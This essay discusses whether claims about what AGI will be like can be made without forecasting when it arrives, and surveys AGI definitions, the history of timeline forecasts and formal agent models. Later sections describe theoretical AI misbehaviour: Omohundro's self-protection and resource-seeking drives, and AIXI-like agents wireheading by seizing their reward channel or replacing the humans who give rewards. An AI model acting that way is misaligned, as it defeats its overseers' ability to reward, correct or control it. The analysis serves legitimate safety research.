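# Whether one can say useful things about what AGI will be like without forecasting when it arrives

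## The difference between saying what AGI will be like and saying when it will come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some writers try to predict when it will arrive. Others try to predict what it will be like: how it will learn, how closely it will resemble a human brain, what goals it will have and how it will pursue them. Several AI safety researchers think that what AGI will be like is easier to foresee than when it will arrive, and that one can therefore say useful things about it without giving a date.

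A property claim is a statement about what AGI will be like that gives no date for its arrival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one in 2008 when he argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if nobody had programmed them to. A date forecast, which people in the field often call a timeline, is a statement or probability distribution about when AGI, or a milestone near it, will arrive. For example, on 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world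 without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

If 2028 begins and the leading companies still need human researchers, even though nobody has slowed development, that would count heavily against the AI Futures Project's forecast. But the forecast leaves open what the AI would be like, so it could come true whether the AI resists being switched off or is indifferent to it. Omohundro's claim would be false if people built many capable systems with many different goals and hardly any of them protected themselves or gathered resources. It is compatible with AGI arriving in 2027, in 2090 or never, since it describes only what such systems would be like if somebody built them.

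### What counts as AGI

Claims about what AGI will be like and claims about when it will come both depend on what "AGI" means, and people have not agreed on that. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it.

Current definitions of AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, measures whether a system matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Other definitions are based on whether AI can replace human labour.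 In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used all of these definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the definitions based on task performance.

Better systems have not settled the matter. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Part of the confusion is that people conflate how general a system is with how well it performs. As Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman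 but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. (Large language models, or LLMs, are neural networks that learn to predict text and then, with further training, to follow instructions, reason and act.) Someone who cares mainly about generality can argue that AGI came years ago.

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast of its arrival by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which the experts' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050, where AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. The gap between that date and the AI Futures Project's 2027 comes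 partly from real disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from the two groups forecasting different events.

The definition of AGI can by itself make a claim about what AGI will be like true or false. For instance, the claim that AGI will learn new skills from a handful of examples is true by definition, and so uninformative, if AGI means a system that acquires skills efficiently. If AGI instead means a system that can do all human intellectual work, the claim is a prediction that could be false, because a system might be able to do all that work only after training on most of the internet.

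The scoring method partly determines whether "AGI will have a good long-term memory" is a finding about machines or a consequence of how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, a score of 57% and found a critical weakness in its long-term memory. With a plain average over ten domains, a system with full marks in nine and zero for memory would still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way of combining the scores, which penalises such imbalance.

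### Where property claims sit among predictions about AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a classification that helps to place property claims. They treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, on the grounds that a person who believes it expects to see different things from a person who does not. They then sort predictions into four types:

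1. *Timelines and outcome predictions* give dates for milestones. One example is the prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's, by the year 2000.
2. *Scenarios* state what will follow if certain conditions hold. For instance, mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to operate and simple to duplicate.
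3. *Plans* state that a given course of action would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
4. *Issues and metastatements* cover problems with some or all approaches to AI, proofs that something is impossible, and general statements about the field.

Armstrong and colleagues put Omohundro's claim under issues and metastatements, and most property claims belong there too, but the two categories don't match exactly. The scenario about unemployment contains a property claim because it supposes that human-level AI could be cheap and easy to copy. The brain-scanning plan implies that the resulting AI would work much as a human brain does. Dated predictions can also contain property claims. Another of the paper's examples, that AIs will be replacing scientists within a decade, is about ability as much as time. Without the date, it is still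 a property claim, but one that is easier to defend and much harder to refute. Some metastatements, however, are not property claims. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His claim is about what it takes to build AGI and leaves open what AGI will be like.

The paper concludes that timeline predictions in general contain "little useful information". Leaving out the date removes one source of error but not others, because the paper also found that predictors of all kinds were overconfident, and that predictions from explicit models did better than those resting on an expert's intuition. Omohundro's claim, according to the paper, rests on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

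### Every AGI, most AGIs, or the first one

A claim about what AGI will be like can apply to every possible AGI, to most designs for one, or to the first one someone builds. Writers often don't say which they mean, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

A claim about every possible AGI needs something like a proof, and a single counterexample defeats it. If it holds, it holds for the first AGI too. A claim about most designs needs some way of counting or weighting designs that do not exist yet, and the right weighting is far from obvious. Applying such a claim to the first AGI also requires assuming that the first AGI will be typical. It may not be, because engineers choose designs for reasons such as cost, familiarity and what customers will pay for. A claim about the first AGI therefore needs facts about the builders and their methods. Those facts also bear on the date, so this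 kind of claim is the hardest to separate from a forecast.

A weaker claim than any of these is that an AGI *could* have some feature. Armstrong and colleagues separate "could" from "very likely would" in Omohundro's argument. They consider it nearly certain that an AI designed for an ordinary goal could come to protect itself and seek resources, because each would help it achieve the goal. They offer humans as possible counterexamples to the stronger claim that an AI very likely would do so. Humans are general intelligences, yet many reject high-powered careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. A defender of the stronger claim has to argue either that AGIs would have different motives from many humans, or that ordinary humans would also develop these drives if they became superintelligent. The defender also has to assume that realistic AI agents are similar enough for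 one statement to be true of almost all of them. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible given simple goals, but unproven.

It is easy to argue for one of these claims and then rely on another. An early example appears in the comments on a blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends asking whether an imagined future is allowed or prohibited, and warns that propositions that seem forced should be relatively rare. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky was not following this advice in the debate over whether an AI might improve itself at explosive speed, because he kept arguing that this was possible and implying that his arguments proved it inevitable.

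### The case for leaving the date open

With those distinctions in place, the case for the whole approach comes down to four steps:

1. The arrival date of AGI depends on many causes that nobody knows.
2. Some properties of AGI depend on only a few causes, which people know or can work out.
3. So people can know those properties without knowing the date.
4. Those properties are enough to guide some decisions.

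For the first premise, it is enough to list what a forecaster would need to know: which discoveries are still missing, how much money and computing power will be available, what governments will do. The AI Futures Project's forecast sets the last of these aside with its proviso about a deliberate slowdown. (How badly past date forecasts have done is a matter of record, and a large one.)

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Its best-known recent defence is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes their view that forecasting succeeds by finding "aspects of the future that become easy calls". We can predict that a particular lottery ticket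 will lose without knowing which numbers will come up. We can also predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though we can't calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Both predictions are easy because nearly all the possible details lead to the same outcome.

The date of AGI's arrival, by contrast, depends on the details. On the book's official site, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* accordingly treats the date as a hard call and does not claim to be able to make it. Another page there, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies to minds smarter than ours the idea that an outcome can be predictable when the details are not. A person playing chess against the program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

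These comparisons explain what an easy call is, but they do less to show that any given claim about AGI is one. Lottery odds come from counting tickets, and confidence in Stockfish comes from a very long record of games, but nobody has a count of possible AGIs or a record of how they behave. Quirk similarly complains that the comparison with physics suggests a certainty close to that of natural law. The book's easy calls are also not equally convincing. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will come to exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve the people who made it. Quirk's doubts are mostly about what a superintelligence would do, rather than what it could do. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that easy calls can fail, and cite Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972 that anyone would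 have expected to kill her.

The third step follows only if the few causes in question stay the same whenever AGI arrives. A little probability makes the condition exact. Let *F* be some feature of AGI and *T* the year in which AGI arrives. Then, supposing that it does arrive,

Pr(*F*) = Σₜ Pr(*F* | *T* = *t*) × Pr(*T* = *t*).

The chance that AGI will have a given feature is the average of the chances for each possible arrival year, weighted by how likely each year is. If the chance is 90% for every year, the average is 90% whatever the date forecast. If it is 90% for an AGI built in 2027 and 30% for one built in 2060, the average could be anywhere in between, and we cannot calculate it without estimating when AGI will arrive.

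On decisions, the page on timing gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but his warning was still worth acting on. Quirk similarly thinks people should not build superintelligence, whether the chance that it turns on them is 10%, 50% or 90%. The fourth premise covers only some decisions because others do need a date. For example, a government deciding whether to fund a fifteen-year programme of safety research would need to know whether it has fifteen years.

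Critics have three main replies. First, dates may be easier to forecast than the first premise claims. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked a detailed dated scenario against events and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. Second, what AGI is like may depend on when it comes, since an AGI built in 2027 would very probably grow out of today's LLMs and one built in 2060 might not. Third, undated claims may be impossible to know, because, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued, nobody can know now what people will only discover later. Or they may be impossible to test until AGI exists, when the answer comes too late to help.

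## Why arrival dates have been hard to forecast

The case for leaving the date open starts from the premise that AGI's arrival depends on many unknown causes. If so, forecasts of the date should have varied widely and often been wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for both disagreement and error in a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

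### The record of dated predictions

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to one year, taking the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range and the 50% year where a forecaster gave probabilities. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and colleagues later put the standard deviation at 26 years, leaving out dates beyond 2100. But more than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of when that was. The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed the same pattern. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose about twenty years because it makes the subject sound important and they will probably have retired before anyone can check.

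The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied also do not support another popular idea, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted arrival dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, where 62 forecasts were labelled "expert authority", exactly the number that the paper had counted as expert. But the label seems to have meant that a forecast rested on expert intuition without further reasons, so an expert who gave reasons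 counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh came out before the correction and repeats the claim.

Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field and found differences. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everybody else. The groups are small. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates people give, but it does not show that experts' dates are more accurate, and the forecasts are still widely scattered.

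The database is also a poor sample of opinion. *When Will AI Be Created?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people who think AI is near are more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Some famous early failures are also less certain than they look. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, who has an entry in the database, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Good's forecasts are better documented, and their dates moved later over time. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would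 come in 1978, and by 1970 the guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would never have published a forecast. The earliest that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, but its answer covered every date from the 2020s onward, so it did not take much foresight.

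Later surveys asked for probabilities. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace and colleagues then ran a much larger series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reused almost all the questions from a 2016 survey. The next wave, in autumn 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six venues, according to AI Impacts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2022 and 2023 the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT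 came out between the two waves. It was reasonable to revise a forecast after seeing it, but a median that moved 13 years in little more than one year had weak support.

Wording matters even more than the passing of a year. The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of the question can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgement.

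### Why experts struggle with this question

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the data, because of research by the psychologist James Shanteau on when expert judgement works. Experts do well on recurring, stable tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and especially on those where they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique, changing problems where feedback comes late or never. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but someone who forecast in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2030 has had no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of Shanteau's conditions clearly favours people who forecast when AI will arrive, which is that everyone expects them to make some errors.

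The same conditions also make AGI's properties hard to predict. Nobody has had feedback on what AGI is like either, and Armstrong and colleagues make this point about the machine's properties as well as its existence. The lack of feedback therefore explains why dates are hard to forecast, but it doesn't show that they are harder to forecast than properties. Date forecasters even have one advantage, because they can predict milestones on the way to AGI and learn within months how accurate they were.

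### Effort, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

A better reason to single out dates is that nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only hard work and resources, which they call "grind", from goals that need insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Moore's law, the exponential growth of computing power, is grind on a very large scale, and the growth is steady because the efforts of many engineers average out.

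Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of a problem that needs insight. Mathematicians had worked on it for generations, and there was no sensible way to predict when someone would prove it. If AGI needs ideas of similar difficulty, forecasts of its arrival should have much wider margins of error. Armstrong and Sotala add that AGI may be even harder to forecast, because nobody knows which insights it requires, while mathematicians at least knew which statement they had to prove.

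According to an anecdote that MIRI retells, the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three open problems by how soon they would be solved, in a lecture in the early 1920s. He thought that probably everyone present would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, and that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none would see a proof that a certain number built from √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The result about √2 was proved within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

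On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge directed the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical reasoning. The Lean community certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

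Hardly any forecasters expected this so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. A year after the survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with the panel's forecast, but nobody would have read that forecast as a warning about the following year.

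The example therefore still supports Armstrong and colleagues' point that nobody in 2014 could have predicted when the proof would come. But it weakens the contrast between effort and insight. AI companies built a machine capable of this work by investing for years in research, computing and training, and test scores showed the improvement as it happened. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. If enough effort can produce a machine that has insights, predicting when that machine will be built partly predicts when the insights will come.

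It is unclear how far this carries over to AGI. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a computer could check any proposed proof. If AGI still needs a new idea, nobody has written down what that idea must achieve, and no program can confirm that someone has found it.

The episode also gives some support to the view that what will happen can be easier to foresee than when. Most mathematicians had long expected, correctly, that the hypothesis was true, though they had no idea when it would be proved. They would have done far worse at describing the proof. In 2014, it would have been as hard to foresee that the proof would be 17 million lines of code found with an AI as to foresee that it would come in November 2026.

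### Dates taken from the brain

Forecasters who treat AGI as a matter of effort need to know how much effort is enough, and many have taken that figure from the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and projected when computers would match it. In 2001 Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023. The most elaborate forecast of this type, a 169-page report by Ajeya Cotra, gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

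Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written largely as imaginary dialogues, argued that all such forecasts start from the wrong facts. How much computing AGI needs depends on how well people understand how to build it. Let *K*(*t*) be what researchers know in year *t*, let *H*(*K*) be the computing power that AGI requires given that knowledge, and let *A*(*t*) be the computing power available. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

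*A*(*t*) ≥ *H*(*K*(*t*)).

Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing, *A*(*t*), from past trends. But nobody has a graph of how knowledge will grow, or of how much computing it would take to build AGI at each level of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, the requirement falls while the supply rises, so the supply eventually meets the requirement. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to predict that somebody will eventually build AGI, but not to predict when.

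On this view, forecasters cannot get the missing figures from the brain, because evolution built it by methods quite unlike engineering. Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the day when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. They probably use computation just as differently, so matching the brain's operations per second is no better a signal that AGI is about to arrive.

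Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec replies, fairly, that an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand would move the date by only ten years if Moore's law continued. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on computing power without relying on the brain. Researchers' computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and their labour by only a few, and Shulman argued that hardware accounts for more of the progress. If so, hardware deserves the most weight in a forecast even when the other factors are uncertain.

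Chess shows why it is hard to settle whether hardware or software contributes more to progress. Paul Christiano calculated that a program using modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have made the computing well over 1,000 times cheaper. But software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms gain so little from extra computing.

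Commenters also disputed the statement in Yudkowsky's essay that Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. Christiano took Moravec to mean that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough before 2010, that a $1,000 home machine would be by 2030, and that AI's great effects would come somewhere in between. Another commenter pointed to Moravec's 1988 phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. If that reading is right, his crude estimate came close to some of the shortest forecasts people make today. That may be luck, but it fits poorly with the essay's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*. Either way, Yudkowsky objects to using the brain to set a date, which leaves open whether the brain is a guide to how AGI will work.

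### Where extending a trend has worked

Extrapolating a trend has worked best when the event being forecast is a point on that trend. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, twenty-eight named later ones and one said never. Kurzweil extrapolated the steady rise in chess programs' strength and was almost exactly right, according to MIRI's article.

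Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) allows a broader test because it contains many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" (27%) or "weakly true" (15%), and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. A second, less rigorous assessment found more failures. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's own assessment, which counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, and they advise trusting the model of exponential growth in computing more than Kurzweil's personal judgement.

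Predicting what computers will do in ten years is easier than predicting when AGI will arrive. As MIRI's article argues, a trend can date AGI only if progress along it is steady enough to extrapolate and reaching a certain level reliably implies that AGI has arrived. Chess met only the first condition. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines, but programs reached that strength without bringing us that close.

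The most influential trend today comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a software task can be, in terms of the time it would take a human expert, before a model's success rate drops below a set level such as 80%. If this "time horizon" is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a target *H* after

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months.

In April 2026 the 80% horizon was an hour and a half. A target of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, was a little over ten doublings away. Reaching it would take about three and a half years if each doubling takes four months, and nearly five years if each takes five and a half. Tripling the target adds only about six months at the faster rate. The forecast therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact target.

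That makes the method fairly robust, but only if a suitable target horizon exists. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the doublings will themselves speed up, which can change the forecast date enormously. For these reasons the AI Futures Project, to which all three belong, now also extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and AI companies' revenue.

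### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot since 2025. At the end of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 his median was mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons from five and a half months to four and, impressed by a new Claude model, had reduced the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group expected it in 2027.

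This last change, of about a year, was mainly due to a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's help sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So even the shortest of the prominent forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress.

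The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has moved much less. Assuming AGI arrives this century, its experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 2047. The panel had not dated AGI in this way in 2025, but it had rated the size of AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale up to 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the same spring survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The institute reports that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

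Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, falls between these two groups. In February 2026 its pooled forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median forecast had once been 50 years away.

Todd scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Many of the best-known forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were also too optimistic, so a reader cannot apply one fixed correction to today's forecasts.

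Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates even when they agree on a definition. The panel's median would leave time for a fifteen-year programme of safety research, whereas the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before such a programme has run for much more than a year.

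## What can be proved about any capable agent

A theorem about every capable agent would apply to AGI whenever it arrived. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about capable agents, but each covers only agents that meet its assumptions. Its value as a prediction therefore depends on whether AGI will meet them.

### Exploratory engineering

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. A pinhead magnified 25,000 times has about the same area as all the encyclopaedia's pages. The smallest dot in a printed picture, shrunk by the same factor, would still be about 32 metal atoms across, which is large enough to write with. Nobody then had a tool that could write so small, but Feynman needed only known physical law to make the argument. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed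 the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014).

The theory of spaceflight also came before the machines. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed *v* that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the rocket's mass at the start and *m*₁ its mass at the end. An object in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a rocket must therefore start out at least 13 times as heavy as it ends, even ignoring gravity and air resistance. Anyone could have worked this out half a century before the first satellite, without knowing when it would fly.

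The engineer Eric Drexler later named this kind of work exploratory engineering. It uses known laws to work out the capabilities of machines that nobody can yet build, so it does not require anyone to foresee a discovery, which Popper thought impossible.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard applied the idea to AI, using formal models of agents in place of laws of physics. They admit that this goes a bit beyond Drexler's definition. The change matters because physical law limits every machine, while a formal model describes only the agents that fit it. Feynman also argued only that tiny writing was possible, whereas the results about AI concern what certain agents would do. Using such a result to predict what AGI will do requires assuming that AGI will be that kind of agent, which no theorem proves.

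Muehlhauser and Hibbard reply that a model can be useful even if nobody ever builds what it describes. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on, and computer security researchers then worked on it. This is a good reason to study formal models of AI, but it supports using them to find possible problems, which is more modest than predicting what AGI will be like.

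### AIXI and the reward signal

The model that Muehlhauser and Hibbard discuss most is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is an ideal agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about at first. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. At step *k* it chooses its action by the rule

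*a*ₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *W*,

where *W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and the small letter after each gives the step. The last step that counts is *m*.
- "max" means taking the action with the highest value, and "arg max" means the action that achieves it.
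- Σₒₖᵣₖ adds up the results for every observation and reward that could come at step *k*.
- *q* is a computer program that might describe how the environment works, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a general-purpose computer. It runs *q* with the agent's actions as input, and its output is a series of observations and rewards.
- *W* is the weight that AIXI gives to one complete history of actions, observations and rewards.

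AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. It learns by discarding programs that fail to reproduce what has happened so far. Each extra bit of length halves a remaining program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI then considers every plan up to step *m*, adds up the weighted rewards each would bring under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan.

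No computer can carry out this calculation in full. But researchers have defined versions that a computer could run in principle, and one approximation plays *Pac-Man* and other simple games. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say the safety results about AIXI-like agents don't depend on infinite computing power. They also acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI.

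In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs if they could. This is because the decision rule adds up the numbers that arrive on the reward channel, regardless of what those numbers were supposed to measure. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step and honest work brings 0.6. Tampering with the reward channel takes ten steps that earn nothing, then has a 90% chance of bringing the full reward at every later step and a 10% chance of bringing nothing. With *m* steps left, honest work is worth 0.6*m* and tampering is worth 0.9(*m* − 10), so tampering is worth more whenever more than 30 steps remain.

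People call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains instead of eating. Daniel Dewey similarly concluded that an agent whose rewards come from people would try to replace those people with a mechanism that gave rewards more reliably.

However, Ring and Orseau found that some types of agent resist wireheading. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid it under three conditions:

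1. The agent starts with some knowledge of its environment, which may be partly random.
2. It has a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes, instead of a reward that arrives from outside.
3. The utility function refers to the agent's internal model of the environment.

If a cleaning robot that values clean rooms considers covering its camera with a picture of a clean room, its internal model still predicts a dirty room, so the plan scores badly. Hibbard got the idea from the fact that most people avoid addictive drugs because they expect addiction to change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

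Hibbard's result means that a capable agent need not wirehead. An agent that meets the three conditions could be as intelligent as one that wireheads. Ring and Orseau's result depends on what the agent maximises, so to apply it to AGI we need to know whether AGI will maximise reward.

### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

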